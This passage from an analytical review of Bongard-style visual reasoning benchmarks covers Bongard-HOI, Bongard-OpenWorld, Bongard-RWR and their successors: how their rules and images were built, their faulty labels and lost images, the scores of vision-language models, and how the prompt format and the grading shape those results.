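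Missing and ambiguous action labels are harder to fix. *CrossHOI-Bench* (Lei, Wang and Tan, 2025) examines HICO-DET, a dataset with the same numbers of actions, objects and pairs as HAKE. One HICO-DET photograph could show a person either boarding an aeroplane or leaving it, but only one answer counts as correct. More careful annotation wouldn't settle such cases, because a still image may not show which action is taking place. In a Bongard problem about boarding aeroplanes, a photograph like this could easily end up on the wrong side. Merging similar actions prevents this only where someone has noticed the similarity.

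Many rules also have few images. Wüst and colleagues wanted at least 50 distinct positives and 50 distinct negatives per rule for an experiment with larger support sets, but only 67 of the 166 test rules had enough. The same photographs therefore appear in many problems, so the 13,941 test problems provide less independent evidence than the same number of problems with distinct photographs would. A small pool also limits the choice of hard negatives. Several of the six negatives may show the same action and so rule out few other explanations. None of them shows the right action with a different object, which is why "holding" could pass for "carry surfboard".

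Photographs of people can also trigger content filters. Fu and colleagues sampled 1,670 problems to test GPT-4V, but could use only 1,149 after excluding those that violated OpenAI's content policy.

The most basic limit is that the rules come from a closed list. All fourteen images in a problem contain the same kind of object, so only the action determines the label. Each object has about six related actions on average, according to Lei and colleagues' 2023 paper. A solver that knows the list can identify the object and then choose from a handful of actions, a much smaller search than Bongard's puzzles require. The revised labels added a few less predictable rules, such as "peel or cut apple" and sitting on a bench with several people. But every rule still describes what a person is doing with an object, and none is about the arrangement of shapes, as in BP #36, or comparing quantities,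 as in BP #27.

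## Bongard-OpenWorld: free-form rules in web photographs

The rules in *Bongard-OpenWorld* (Wu, Ma and colleagues, 2023) are short descriptions, such as "rusty bolts", "boats docked at the pier" or "a man without beard", and are not limited to a fixed list of actions and objects. No two problems share a rule. The dataset has about 1,010 problems, with 610 for training, 200 for validation and 200 for testing. Each problem has twelve support images and two queries, one positive and one negative.

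### Where the rules come from

Nearly three quarters of the rules come from CC-3M, a collection of 3.3 million captioned images from the web. Wu and colleagues extracted candidate rules in three steps:

1. They cut each caption down to its main words. In an example from Wu and colleagues' conference slides, "a worker helps to clear the debris" becomes "worker help clear debris".
2. They took every run of two to five neighbouring words and counted how often each one occurred.
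3. They split the captions into groups of 300 and kept the three most frequent runs in each group.

Using small groups of captions brings in rarer subjects, because a run of words can reach the top three in a group of 300 captions with only a few occurrences. The most frequent runs in the whole collection would mostly describe very common scenes. The method also produces fragments that can't be photographed, such as "help clear", so people checked whether the candidates made sense. The final rules average 3.3 words.

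Most of these rules were about objects and their simple attributes. To get harder ones, Wu and colleagues asked annotators to write rules that need common sense or factual knowledge, often by revising candidates from the captions. These make up 26.6% of the benchmark and fall into nine categories:

| Category | Share of all rules | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Colour, material or shape | 5.7% | Bamboo baskets |
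| Unusual observations | 4.7% | The moonlight reflected in the lake at night |
| Function or state | 3.0% | Small animals that can fly |
| Factual knowledge | 2.8% | Capital of the US |
| People with objects | 2.7% | People holding the American flag |
| Food | 2.5% | Spicy foods |
| Broad categories | 2.0% | Rescue vehicles |
| Relationships | 1.9% | Books stacked on top of each other |
| And, or, not | 1.5% | The room corner without people |

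Some of these rules require much more knowledge than others. For "rescue vehicles", the solver has to know what an ambulance and a fire engine have in common. "Persons riding bicycles" is also on the common-sense list, although it would fit easily into Bongard-HOI.

### Hard negatives from a language model

For each rule, Wu and colleagues had ChatGPT write ten sentences describing possible positive images and ten describing possible negative ones. The positive sentences contain every word of the rule plus some distracting detail. For "bird fly", the examples in the prompt include a bird flying over a river, birds flying in a V formation and a paper cut-out of a flying bird.

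Each negative sentence leaves out one word of the rule. A bird perched on a branch leaves out "flying" and an aeroplane over mountains leaves out "bird", so neither "bird" nor "flying" alone can be the rule. Bongard-HOI has only negatives like the perched bird, with the right object and the wrong action.

Annotators then picked some of the sentences, searched the web for matching images and assembled the problem. The balance of negatives therefore depends on which sentences they picked. The negatives for "rubber kayak in the water" include both rubber kayaks and boats in the water, so neither half of the rule is enough. For "person riding bicycle", the negatives that Wu and colleagues mention are people pushing bicycles and people carrying them. The rule could still be just "riding" unless another negative shows someone riding something else, such as a horse.

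In a last round of checks, a participant flagged problems that broke the format and fixed them by replacing images or rewording the rule.

### Queries chosen to be atypical

The annotators also collected several candidate queries for each side, using sentences that they had not used for the support images. Wu and colleagues then chose the least typical candidate, as measured by CLIP features. For the positive query, this means

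$$q^{+} = \underset{I \in C^{+}}{\arg\max}\; d\big(e(I),\, \bar{e}^{+}\big)$$

where $C^{+}$ is the set of positive candidates, $e(I)$ is the feature vector of image $I$, $\bar{e}^{+}$ is the average vector of the positive images and $d$ is the distance between two vectors. They chose the negative query in a similar way. If the positives for "bird fly" were all photographs of birds against the sky, the method would probably pick the paper cut-out as the query.

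As a result, solvers that rely on resemblance fail. Wu and colleagues tested a simple classifier much like the closest-average one that scored 68.9% on Bongard-HOI. On Bongard-OpenWorld, their classifier scored 10.5% with CLIP features and about 15% with features from two other image networks, far below the 50% expected from guessing.

But on a two-way choice, a score of 10.5% also means that a solver that always chose the side the query resembles less would score 89.5%, almost as high as people, without forming any rule. Nothing would lead a model that has never seen the benchmark to answer this way, but a model trained on its problems could learn to. The trained models of 2023 didn't learn it well, since none scored above 64%.

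With CLIP features, the few-shot method ProtoNet reached 71.3% on Bongard-HOI but only 58.3% on Bongard-OpenWorld. Wu and colleagues attribute the difference to free-form rules, but it could equally come from the Bongard-OpenWorld queries, which they selected to be hard for CLIP.

### The first results

Wu and colleagues tried four families of method:

- Few-shot learners trained on the 610 training problems and output a label directly.
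- A captioning model described each image once, and a language model labelled the query from the captions alone.
- The language model could also ask the captioning model follow-up questions before answering.
- A logical procedure used GPT-4 to extract concepts from the captions, and kept those found in at least four of the six positives. It went back to the images to check for concepts that the captions had missed. A query counted as positive only if it had every concept that remained.

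They also showed the images directly to three vision-language models. Two of these, OpenFlamingo and Otter, scored 49.3%. The third was GPT-4V.

| Method | Short rules (up to 3 words) | Long rules | Common-sense rules | Other rules | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNAIL, the best few-shot learner | 66.1% | 61.5% | 63.6% | 64.1% | 64.0% |
| GPT-4 with captions | 67.3% | 59.7% | 59.3% | 65.6% | 63.8% |
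| Logical procedure | 58.3% | 52.2% | 56.4% | 55.2% | 55.5% |
| GPT-4V | 54.6% | 53.3% | 50.9% | 55.2% | 54.0% |
| ChatGPT with follow-up questions | 52.3% | 45.6% | 57.3% | 46.2% | 49.3% |
| People | 91.7% | 90.1% | 89.1% | 91.7% | 91.0% |

The top two methods are effectively tied, since SNAIL's lead of 0.2 points is about one answer on the 400-query test set. Wu and colleagues write that SNAIL beat GPT-4 on every measure, but GPT-4 scored higher in their results on short rules and on rules that don't need common sense.

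SNAIL needed good image features. It scored 49.8% when its image network was not pretrained and 61.3% when the network was pretrained on a huge collection of captioned images. Training SNAIL to describe the rule as well as label the query raised its score to 64.0%.

Most methods that beat guessing did worse on long rules. GPT-4 also scored about six points lower on common-sense rules than on other rules, but that difference could easily be chance, since only about a quarter of the test problems have common-sense rules, which gives a little over 100 queries. SNAIL did about equally well on common-sense and other rules.

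GPT-4 did better from captions than GPT-4V did from the images. GPT-4V received all thirteen images pasted into a single picture, which may have obscured some detail. But captions can also omit details needed to apply the rule. In one problem about snow-covered branches, the captioning model described the bird in the query image but left out the branches, so GPT-4 gave the wrong label even though it had inferred the right rule from the other captions.

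These scores are now out of date. HyperAI's *Visual Reasoning On Bongard Openworld* leaderboard lists later results above 90% for methods in which a model first describes the images.

### The human score

The 91% figure for people is hard to interpret because Wu and colleagues give so little detail. Their paper refers to a human study in its results section, but that section contains only the scores, not the number of participants, how the researchers recruited them or what instructions they received. The conference slides add only that the participants were amateurs.

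Jiang and colleagues described how they chose and paid their 35 workers for Bongard-HOI. Without such details for Bongard-OpenWorld, it is unclear whether its human score of 91% is typical of people in general or of a few careful solvers. The score is enough to show that most of the problems are solvable and that the models of 2023 were far behind, but it is too imprecise to settle whether a model at 93% is better than people.

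### Faulty labels

In their work on vision-language programs, Wüst and colleagues tested models on all 200 test problems and noticed that some of the labels were wrong. They describe four cases:

- In task 23, the rule is "wooden floor living room". Two of the six positives show a dining area and a staircase, which have wooden floors but aren't living rooms.
- In task 47, the rule is "tomato dishes", but one of the negatives is clearly a tomato dish. One of the positives is a pizza, while the negative query is also a pizza, with tomatoes visible on it.
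- In task 76, the rule is "gift box pink ribbon". The support images are correct, but both queries show white ribbons.
- In task 92, the rule is "statue buddha intricate carvings". The positives do show statues of the Buddha, but the positive query shows statues of Hindu deities.

The first two make the rule harder to learn. In task 23, the official rule mislabels two of the twelve support images, so a solver that uses strict elimination has to reject that rule.

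In tasks 76 and 92, a solver can learn the right rule and still be marked wrong on a query. Wüst and colleagues call both query labels in task 76 arbitrary, but the negative one is correct because a white ribbon breaks the rule. A solver who had learned the rule would call both queries negative and get one of them right. In task 92, the correct rule gives the wrong answer for the positive query according to the official label, while the incorrect rule "carved religious statue" gives the right one.

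Wüst and colleagues use these faults to explain why Bongard-OpenWorld was the only one of five datasets where program search didn't produce the best overall score. They compared program search, which tests many small logical programs against the labelled images, with direct prompting.

They argue that a model answering in ordinary language tends to give a plausible but loose rule, which can still fit the images when a few labels are wrong. For task 23, a model might say "home interiors with wooden floors", which covers the dining area and the staircase as well as the living rooms.

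The program search can't disregard mistaken labels, because it ranks programs first by how many support images they label correctly. In task 23, "wooden floor and living room" can get at most ten out of twelve, so it loses to any program that gets eleven or twelve, even one that relies on a coincidence. The winning program has fitted the labelling mistakes and is likely to fail on the queries.

This is a reasonable explanation, but Wüst and colleagues didn't test it by correcting the labels and running the search again. The rules may also be part of the problem. Wüst and colleagues build their programs from objects, properties and actions, and they acknowledge that rules such as "living room" or "aerial view" don't always correspond to an object. A less strict program search could also tolerate a few errors in a short rule, as the model of Goodman and colleagues does.

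It is also unclear how common the faults are. Wüst and colleagues call them systematic and say they affect multiple tasks, but give examples rather than an overall error rate. The four documented cases are 2% of the test set, but the true share could be much higher, and how much the faults distort a score depends on that share. The faults may also explain some of the 9% of answers that people got wrong.

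### Missing images

Bongard-OpenWorld has also become harder to download in full, because its published links work only as long as other people's websites keep the photographs online. In July 2026, less than three years after the benchmark came out, Huang, Wang and colleagues reported in *Retrieved Images as Visual Thought* that they could retrieve all fourteen images for only 44 of the 200 test problems (22%).

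Losing roughly one image in ten would explain the loss of more than three quarters of the problems. If each image independently has a 90% chance of still being available, the chance that all fourteen images in a problem are available is $0.9^{14} \approx 0.23$.

Huang and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on the 88 remaining queries. It scored 46.6% without support images, which is consistent with guessing, and 72.7% with them. This comparison is sound because the model and the queries were the same both times.

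Comparing the 72.7% with scores from other papers is much riskier. With only 88 queries, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 63% to 81%, which includes SNAIL's 64.0%. One faulty label can change the score by 1.1 points, compared with 0.25 in the full test set.

The surviving problems may also differ from the lost ones. Huang and colleagues argue that the loss is unrelated to difficulty, because they dropped a problem only when an image failed to download or open. That rules out deliberate selection, but photographs of some subjects, such as famous landmarks, might still stay online longer than photographs of others, such as rusty bolts. One could check by comparing older models' scores on the 44 surviving problems with their scores on all 200.

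Huang and colleagues sensibly treat the published results only as a reference point, but they misquote GPT-4V's original score as 64.0%, which was SNAIL's score. GPT-4V scored 54.0%, so the gap between it and GPT-4.1 is about 19 points instead of 9.

Wüst and colleagues report using all 200 test problems in a 2026 CVPR paper, so some researchers still have the complete set. Two recent papers can therefore both report a "Bongard-OpenWorld" score even though one used more than four times as many problems as the other. The scores are directly comparable only if both papers list the problems they used, or if someone runs both models on the same set.

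## Bongard-RWR: the original abstract rules in photographs

Early vision-language models did better on photographs than on Bongard's drawings. Małkiński and colleagues showed GPT-4o whole problems and asked it to state the rule. It found the rule in 17 of the 100 original problems, 35 of 100 from Bongard-HOI and 40 of 100 from Bongard-OpenWorld.

One explanation is that the models were trained on far more photographs than line drawings. Another is that the rules are easier, since "swing a tennis racket" is a more familiar idea than "convex". These scores can't distinguish between the two explanations, because both the images and the rules differ.

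Małkiński and colleagues built Bongard-RWR (Real-World Representations) by keeping Bongard's rules and replacing the drawings with photographs. If the drawings were the main obstacle, models should do much better on this version.

### Building the 60 problems

The researchers began with a mostly automatic procedure, which they ran on all hundred original problems:

1. GPT-4o translated the rule into ten pairs of real-world descriptions, with one description for each side.
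2. A program downloaded up to 15 photographs per description from Pexels, a stock-photo site.
3. GPT-4o checked each photograph and rejected it if it didn't illustrate its own side of the rule or was hard to tell from the other side.
4. The program stopped when three of the ten pairs had two good photographs per side, which makes six images per side.

Using three descriptions makes accidental rules less likely. If all six triangles were slices of pizza, "pizza" would fit the labels as well as "triangle".

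The procedure produced 50 problems, but many of them illustrated their rules badly. The researchers discarded 14, chose better photographs for another 24, and kept only 12 unchanged. They then added 17 problems for which they chose the translation and the photographs themselves, and seven for which they built and photographed small scenes. BP #41, about circles on a straight line, is one of the seven.

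People therefore shaped 48 of the 60 problems. This doesn't seem to have affected how hard those problems were for models, since Małkiński and colleagues found no visible link between how they made a problem and whether any model solved it.

### Two problems in both forms

In the photographic version of BP #31, which contrasts one line with two, the solver also has to decide what counts as a line. Reviewers checking candidate images for a later version of the benchmark rejected a picture with a single white line in front of a car because two yellow lines were visible in the background.

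BP #98 contrasts triangles with quadrangles. Bongard drew the shapes on a hatched background, which makes them harder to pick out. In the photographic version, the left side includes slices of cake and pizza and boats with triangular sails, while the right side includes modern buildings, a sandwich and a plate of toast. The photographs don't reproduce the hatching, so the two versions differ in more than drawing style.

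### Drawings against photographs

Małkiński and colleagues tested eight models and compared several ways of prompting them. The table shows the share of problems the four strongest models solved when they saw the whole problem at once, and when they first described each image separately and worked from the descriptions.

| Model | Drawings, whole problem | Photographs, whole problem | Drawings, descriptions | Photographs, descriptions |
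|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 17% | 8.3% | 17% | 13.3% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 6% | 1.7% | 15% | 8.3% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 7% | 5.0% | 21% | 11.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 13% | 1.7% | 19% | 21.7% |

The other four models solved at most four of the drawn problems and one of the photographic ones with either method.

People did much better than the models. Thirty participants, mostly master's students, solved an average of 39.2 of the 60 photographic problems (65%), and each problem was solved by at least one person. The weakest participant solved 23. The eight models combined, across all prompting methods, solved 22 or 23 (Małkiński and colleagues give both figures).

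Małkiński and colleagues conclude that models do badly on Bongard's problems because of a general weakness in abstract visual reasoning, not because the images are drawings. Switching to photographs didn't help, which counts against the simplest version of the drawing explanation.

But the photographs seem to have made the problems harder, which the general explanation doesn't predict. The percentages in the table aren't fully comparable, because they cover 100 drawn problems and 60 photographic ones. It is better to compare results on the same problems in both forms. Models solved 22 problems only as drawings and four only as photographs. If the two forms were equally hard, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about once in 1,900 times. If the total solved as photographs is 22, models solved 40 of the 60 problems as drawings, nearly twice as many.

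### Whether photographs distract

Models could be failing on the drawings and the photographs for different reasons. They might have trouble reading the drawings and trouble ignoring the many details in the photographs that have nothing to do with the rule. Scores would then be low on both versions even without a single general weakness.

BP #3, which contrasts outlined figures with solid ones, is a good example of such a distraction. Given the photographs, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered that one side showed practical, everyday things and the other decorative ones. Both sides contain a red coffee cup on a saucer, and the relevant difference is the colour of the saucer's rim. At least one model solved the drawn version.

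A multiple-choice test also suggests that photographs add difficulty. Małkiński and colleagues gave models 16 possible rules, so guessing would be right 6.25% of the time. InternVL2.5 78B, a large open model, chose correctly for 70% of the drawn problems but only 38% of the photographic ones. The gap was smaller for Qwen2-VL 72B, which scored 41% on the drawings and 32% on the photographs, but the weakest model did better on the photographs.

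InternVL2.5 also scored 99% on Bongard-HOI in the same format, so its difficulty was with abstract rules in photographs, not with photographs in general. The Bongard-HOI test was also easier because a model can rule out most of the wrong answers by recognizing an object such as a tennis racket.

Małkiński and colleagues also tried to remove some of the distraction by making the photographs grey, cropping them to squares, or both. They asked models to assign two query images to opposite sides of each problem. Phi-3.5-Vision, a small Microsoft model, placed both correctly in one problem with the original photographs, 16 with grey ones, and 18 with grey, cropped ones.

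A solver that put one image on each side at random would get about 30 problems right, so a score of one means that the model mostly failed to give a usable answer, for example by putting both images on the same side. Its improvement may only mean that it followed the format more often, so it is not strong evidence for distraction. Only two of the eight models in this test got above 30 on any version, and neither got above 35.

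In three of the four problems that models solved only as photographs, the photographs changed something besides the style, which is another limit of the matching. In BP #98, for example, the hatching is missing. In BP #87, which contrasts four parts with five, more of the photographs show separate objects, such as four slices of orange, instead of one object with several parts. Separate objects are probably easier to count.

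Both the rule and the image seem to affect performance. Models did worse on abstract rules than on everyday ones, and worse still when the abstract rules were shown in photographs. A cleaner test of distraction would use the same rule in plain and cluttered photographs.

### Bongard-RWR+: 5,400 generated problems

Sixty problems are also too few to compare kinds of rule reliably. Pawlonka, Małkiński and Mańdziuk (2025), in *Bongard-RWR+*, used an image generator to make more:

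1. Pixtral-12B, a vision-language model, received each Bongard-RWR photograph along with its rule. It wrote one description for the generator to follow and one for it to avoid, such as "socks with vertical lines" and "socks with horizontal lines".
2. A language model wrote 15 variations on the first description, keeping the rule and changing other details. A man with a surfboard became a woman with a surfboard, for instance.
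3. Flux.1-dev, an image generator, made pictures from these descriptions.
4. Two people independently marked each picture as fitting the left side, the right side or neither. They agreed on 77% of the pictures and settled the rest by discussion. In total, they discarded about 30%.
5. A program put together ten left sides and ten right sides for each source problem, favouring images that looked different from one another. Each side had six support images and one query image. Pairing every left side with every right side gave 100 problems.

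This worked for 54 of the 60 source problems, which gives 5,400. For the other six, the generator didn't produce enough acceptable pictures.

The new problems contain 4,157 different images, each of which appears in about 18 problems on average, and they cover only 49 distinct rules. The larger set gives a steadier score for each rule but adds no new rules.

Pawlonka and colleagues used several answer formats. The table gives the best score of any open model and the scores of Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was the best of three commercial models in a smaller test.

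| Task | Chance | Best open model | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the rule from 2 options | 50% | 91% | not tested |
| Choose the rule from 16 options | 6.25% | 57% | 82% |
| Label one query image | 50% | 50% | 65% |
| Label two query images, one from each side | 50% | 50% | not tested |
| Label one query from descriptions of the images | 50% | 58% | 70% |
| Label two queries from descriptions | 50% | 56% | not tested |

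For tasks with two queries, chance accuracy is 50% if the solver assigns one query to each side, as the instructions imply, and 25% if it guesses each label separately. In another format, models wrote the rule in their own words, and all of them scored poorly on automatic measures of how closely their wording matched the official rule.

The open models often picked the right rule from a list, but they labeled new images no better than chance. A list of 16 rules makes the task easier because many of the wrong options are unrelated to the images. A simple classifier that compared image features scored 52% with one query, slightly above all four open models.

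### Which kinds of rule are hard

Pawlonka and colleagues sorted the rules into nine kinds. When given 16 options, InternVL2.5 chose correctly about 75% of the time for rules about size, shape or branching. It scored below 50% for contour, rotation and angle, still far above the 6.25% expected from guessing.

The contrast is larger for individual rules. The table lists some of InternVL2.5's best results at labelling queries from descriptions and some of its worst at choosing from four rules.

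| Rule | Kind | Task | Chance | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One figure or two | Count | Label a query from descriptions | 50% | 98% |
| Three parts or four | Count | Label a query from descriptions | 50% | 93% |
| Large or small figures | Size | Label a query from descriptions | 50% | 84% |
| An acute angle pointing inward, or none | Rotation | Choose from 4 rules | 25% | 43% |
| Outlined or solid figures | Contour | Choose from 4 rules | 25% | 22% |
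| Long sides curving inward or outward | Angle | Choose from 4 rules | 25% | 16% |

These are extreme cases from two different tasks, so they exaggerate the difference between the kinds of rule. The averages with four options were 73% for rotation, 69% for angle and 56% for contour. The low score for outlined and solid figures is still striking, because Foundalis's program reliably solved BP #3, which has the same rule but uses drawings.

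Accuracy on counting also depended on the input format. For "one figure or two", InternVL2.5 labelled 98% of queries correctly from descriptions but at most 58% from images. A description such as "a single apple on a table" almost states the rule, but descriptions seldom mention which way an angle points.

The commercial models did much better on counting from images. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 both scored 100% on "one figure or two", and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 97%.

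### What generated images add or hide

Generated images can add accidental rules. If most of the images for "vertical" show trees, "nature" and "green" fit too, whereas few other rules fit a set that includes a tree, a building and a standing person. Pawlonka and colleagues divided the problems into three groups by how varied their images were. With 16 options, InternVL2.5 scored 50% on the least varied group and 62% on the most varied. This supports the idea that irrelevant content misleads models, although the groups could also differ in their mix of rules.

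The generator also limits which rules the benchmark can include. It couldn't reliably draw figures nested inside figures inside figures, so the rule of BP #71 is missing. Reviewers discarded 39% of the pictures for rotation rules, compared with 14% for branching and similarity. Some rejected pictures were wrong, such as a flower with six petals for a rule about four or five parts, and others were ambiguous, such as a chain whose ends were outside the frame.

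Reviewers probably missed some flawed pictures, and these may be most common for the rules that are hardest to draw. These flaws could explain part of the low score on rotation. They are unlikely to explain all of the differences between kinds of rule, because reviewers also discarded 30% of the pictures for counting rules, and models did very well on several of those rules.

Pawlonka and colleagues argue that generated images work as well as real ones for testing models. They compared the two on smaller problems, with two or three images per side, and found that model accuracy correlated above 0.99. But each correlation uses only four data points, one each for 2, 4, 8 and 16 answer options. Accuracy falls as the number of options rises on almost any multiple-choice test, so two different tests could easily correlate this strongly.

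Average accuracy on real and generated images differed by at most 10 percentage points for 40 of the 54 source problems. It differed by more than 20 points for seven, and the generated images were easier in all seven. Generated images are therefore a reasonable substitute overall but can make some rules too easy. This may be because the generator works from a written description that states the rule, so the relevant feature may be more prominent than in a photograph taken for another purpose.

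### Satellite and aerial images

*BMRS* (2026) extends the format with 122 problems made from satellite, aircraft and drone images. Some are versions of Bongard's originals, including BP #16, which contrasts clockwise and counterclockwise spirals. Others depend on recognizing objects, such as boats on one side and aircraft on the other. Solvers have to state the rule in words.

ChatGPT 5.5 Pro solved 89.3% of the problems and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 86.9%, while 113 human participants averaged 74.5%. Both models beat the human average in all seven categories of rule. The best open model, Qwen-3-VL, solved 42.6%, and the best model designed for satellite and aerial images solved 20.5%.

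Rules about position and orientation were the hardest for people, who solved slightly more than half of them. ChatGPT solved 85% and Gemini 75%, but no open model solved more than 8%. So the weakness with spatial rules seen in earlier results is not a fixed limit of vision-language models, though open models of this size still had it.

*BMRS* also uses an older model, LLaVA-1.6 7B, to argue that the type of image is not the main obstacle. The model solved 13% of the new problems when it saw the whole problem at once, but none of the Bongard-RWR problems in the earlier study. This comparison is weak because the two studies used versions of the model built on different language models, and because 30% of the *BMRS* problems are about what kind of object a picture shows. These were the easiest for most of the models, and Bongard-RWR has no problems of this kind.

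The commercial models may have been trained on puzzles of this kind. One of ChatGPT's answers mentioned Bongard-HOI by name, which suggests that its training data included material about these benchmarks. Such material could have helped it recognize the format but wouldn't have supplied the rules of the new problems.

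## How the problem is put to a model and what counts as an answer

The same twelve images can become several different tests, depending on what the model has to return. One Bongard-RWR problem, for example, has the rule "round objects". Its positive images show things like doughnuts, coins, clocks and wheels, and its negatives show things like croissants, notebooks and cases of money. A researcher can ask at least five different questions about it:

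| Format | Question | Score from guessing |
|---|---|---|
| State the rule | What do the positive images share that the negatives lack? | About 0% |
| Judge a proposed rule | Is the rule "round objects"? | 50% |
| Sort two images | One of these new images is positive and one is negative. Which is which? | 50% |
| Label one image | Is this new image positive or negative? | 50% |
| State a rule, then apply it | What is the rule? Then, separately: does this new image follow it? | 50% |

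Scores depend heavily on the format. Małkiński and colleagues tested models from 2024 on the same problems in the first three formats. On 100 Bongard-HOI problems, Claude 3.5 Sonnet sorted both new images correctly in 99, but stated the right rule in only 5 when given the whole problem at once.

### Stating the rule in words

This is Bongard's original format, and the hard part is grading the answers.

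Małkiński and colleagues used four commercial models to compare each answer with the official rule, and counted an answer as correct if at least two models accepted it. The grading was too lenient at first. When the researchers instructed the models to match the rule "strictly", two of the four rejected every answer. The final prompt required a strict logical match and included one example each of a right and a wrong answer.

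With this prompt, the vote agreed with human grading on 99 of 100 answers to Bongard's original problems. That figure is somewhat flattering, because people checked only the answers that at least one judge had accepted and assumed that the rest were wrong. On 20 Bongard-OpenWorld answers, agreement was 90%. The two disagreements were both debatable:

- The rule was "underground tunnels beneath the city", and GPT-4o answered that the positive images were mostly indoors or underground. People accepted this and the judges didn't.
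- The rule was "a woman wearing a white wedding dress". GPT-4o got the positives right but said that the women in the negatives wore colours other than white, and one of them wore a white suit. The judges accepted this and people didn't.

The four judges were also among the eight models tested, so a commercial model needed only one vote besides its own. The judges saw only text, so they could not tell when a model had found a rule that differed from the official one but still fitted all twelve images.

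A model can also get credit for a rule that it made fit by choosing what to count in each image. For the photographic version of BP #87 (four parts against five), the judges accepted Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answer that each positive image contained exactly four of something. The model reached four in one image by counting fingers and leaving out a hidden thumb, and in another by adding up a key, a keychain, a watch or compass, and a leather strap.

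### Three ways of showing the images

Małkiński and colleagues tried direct, descriptive and contrastive methods. In the direct method, the model sees the whole problem at once. In the descriptive method, it works from separate descriptions of the images. In the contrastive method, it compares the images in pairs, one from each side, and states a rule from its six comparisons.

The table shows how many of 100 problems from each benchmark the four commercial models and the best open one solved.

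| Model | HOI, direct | HOI, descriptive | HOI, contrastive | OpenWorld, direct | OpenWorld, descriptive | OpenWorld, contrastive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 35 | 42 | 18 | 40 | 46 | 19 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22 | 45 | 5 | 21 | 57 | 12 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 23 | 40 | 15 | 13 | 32 | 11 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 5 | 44 | 13 | 10 | 53 | 21 |
| Pixtral 12B | 28 | 27 | 7 | 33 | 34 | 14 |

Every commercial model scored higher with descriptions. Claude rose from last to second among these five models on both benchmarks, so its low direct scores reflect how it handled a picture of twelve small photographs more than its ability to find a rule.

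The contrastive results are more surprising, since people also compare images from opposite sides. Małkiński and colleagues see in them a basic difference between how humans and machines solve problems. But the results may instead be due to how the images were paired. People learn best from pairs that are nearly alike, whereas these images were paired by order, the first positive with the first negative and so on. Two unrelated photographs differ in many ways, and a short comparison may easily leave out the one that matters.

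In another variant, the model went through the images of one side in a single conversation, refining a shared description, and then did the same for the other side. This variant did much worse than separate descriptions. Claude's score fell from 44 to 6 on Bongard-HOI and from 53 to 13 on Bongard-OpenWorld. A likely reason is that the model had to summarize the positives before seeing any negatives, so it could leave out the detail that turned out to be the rule.

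### Judging a proposed rule

A model that only has to accept or reject a rule doesn't need to come up with one. Małkiński and colleagues asked about each problem twice, once with the official rule and once with a rule from a different problem. The next table shows the percentage of problems answered correctly in this task and in sorting two images.

| Model | HOI, accept right rule | HOI, reject wrong rule | HOI, sort two images | RWR, accept right rule | RWR, reject wrong rule | RWR, sort two images |
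|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 73 | 100 | 99 | 37 | 98 | 25 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 60 | 96 | 95 | 43 | 87 | 32 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 32 | 100 | 99 | 17 | 100 | 40 |
| Pixtral 12B | 100 | 33 | 86 | 97 | 15 | 43 |

A model's score on the correct rules in this test means little without its score on the wrong ones, and vice versa. On Bongard-HOI, Pixtral accepted every correct rule but also two thirds of the wrong ones, while Claude rejected every wrong rule but also two thirds of the correct ones. Averaging the two scores gives nearly the same result for both models, 66.5% for Pixtral and 66% for Claude.

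A wrong rule is also easy to reject when it names an object that isn't in the pictures, as happens in the multiple-choice test. A harder test would include near misses, such as "holding a surfboard" when the correct rule is "carry surfboard".

### Sorting two images

The prompt says that the two new images belong to different sides, and the model gets credit only if it places both correctly.

When a model is given two new images and asked which one follows the rule, it can choose the one that better fits the positive examples without deciding whether either image follows the rule. For example, if the positives included a coin and a clock and the new images were a plate and a book, a model that hadn't identified "round" as the rule might still choose the plate because it looks more like them.

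GPT-4o's results suggest that something like this happened on Bongard-HOI. A model that applied the correct rule in 35 problems and sorted at random in the other 65 would get about 67 pairs right, but GPT-4o got 99 right. It may have used more correct rules than it stated, but partly correct rules and resemblance between images would also raise its score.

On Bongard-RWR, all the models scored below 50%, which may again partly reflect answers that put both images on the same side.

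### Labelling one image

When there is a single query image, the model can compare it only with the support images. Vaishnav and Tammet (2025), in *A Cognitive Paradigm Approach to Probe the Perception-Reasoning Interface in VLMs*, tested this format on Bongard-OpenWorld and called it Direct Visual Rule Learning. The model receives all thirteen images in one prompt. It writes an analysis, a rule, a description of the query and a label, but only the label counts towards the accuracy score.

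GPT-4o labelled 80.0% of queries correctly and Gemini 2.0 82.2%. GPT-4o was right on 93.6% of positive queries but only 66.4% of negative ones, so it called too many images positive.

Sorting two images hides this kind of bias. Suppose the model gives each image a score for how well it fits the rule, and that the scores of positives and negatives follow two bell curves of equal width. To label one image, the model needs a cut-off, and a badly placed cut-off costs accuracy. To sort two, it just picks the higher score. The chance of sorting a pair correctly is then

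$$P = \Phi\left(\frac{\Phi^{-1}(p_+) + \Phi^{-1}(p_-)}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

where $p_+$ and $p_-$ are the shares of positive and negative queries that the model labels correctly one at a time, and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. For GPT-4o, $p_+ = 0.936$ and $p_- = 0.664$, which gives $P \approx 0.92$. Małkiński and colleagues measured 94% for GPT-4o on a different sample of Bongard-OpenWorld problems. So 80% in one paper and 94% in the other could easily describe the same ability.

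The two papers' results are harder to reconcile on Bongard-HOI, where GPT-4o correctly labelled 68.5% of single queries but correctly sorted 99% of pairs. An unbiased model at 68.5% would sort only about 75% of pairs correctly. A strong bias would raise that figure, but probably not to 99%, so differences in the prompts or the samples must matter too.

### Stating a rule, then applying it

The fifth format splits the task into two prompts. Wüst and colleagues used it as the baseline in their work on vision-language programs.

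The first prompt includes all twelve support images and identifies the positives. It instructs the model to describe each image, infer a rule that applies to every positive and to no negative, and then confirm that the rule doesn't hold for the negatives. The model has to finish with one concise rule in a fixed format.

The second prompt contains that rule and a query image, and the model must answer only "Yes" or "No" to whether the image follows the rule. The support images don't appear again, so the model can use only what it wrote in the rule, not a vague sense that the query looks like the positives.

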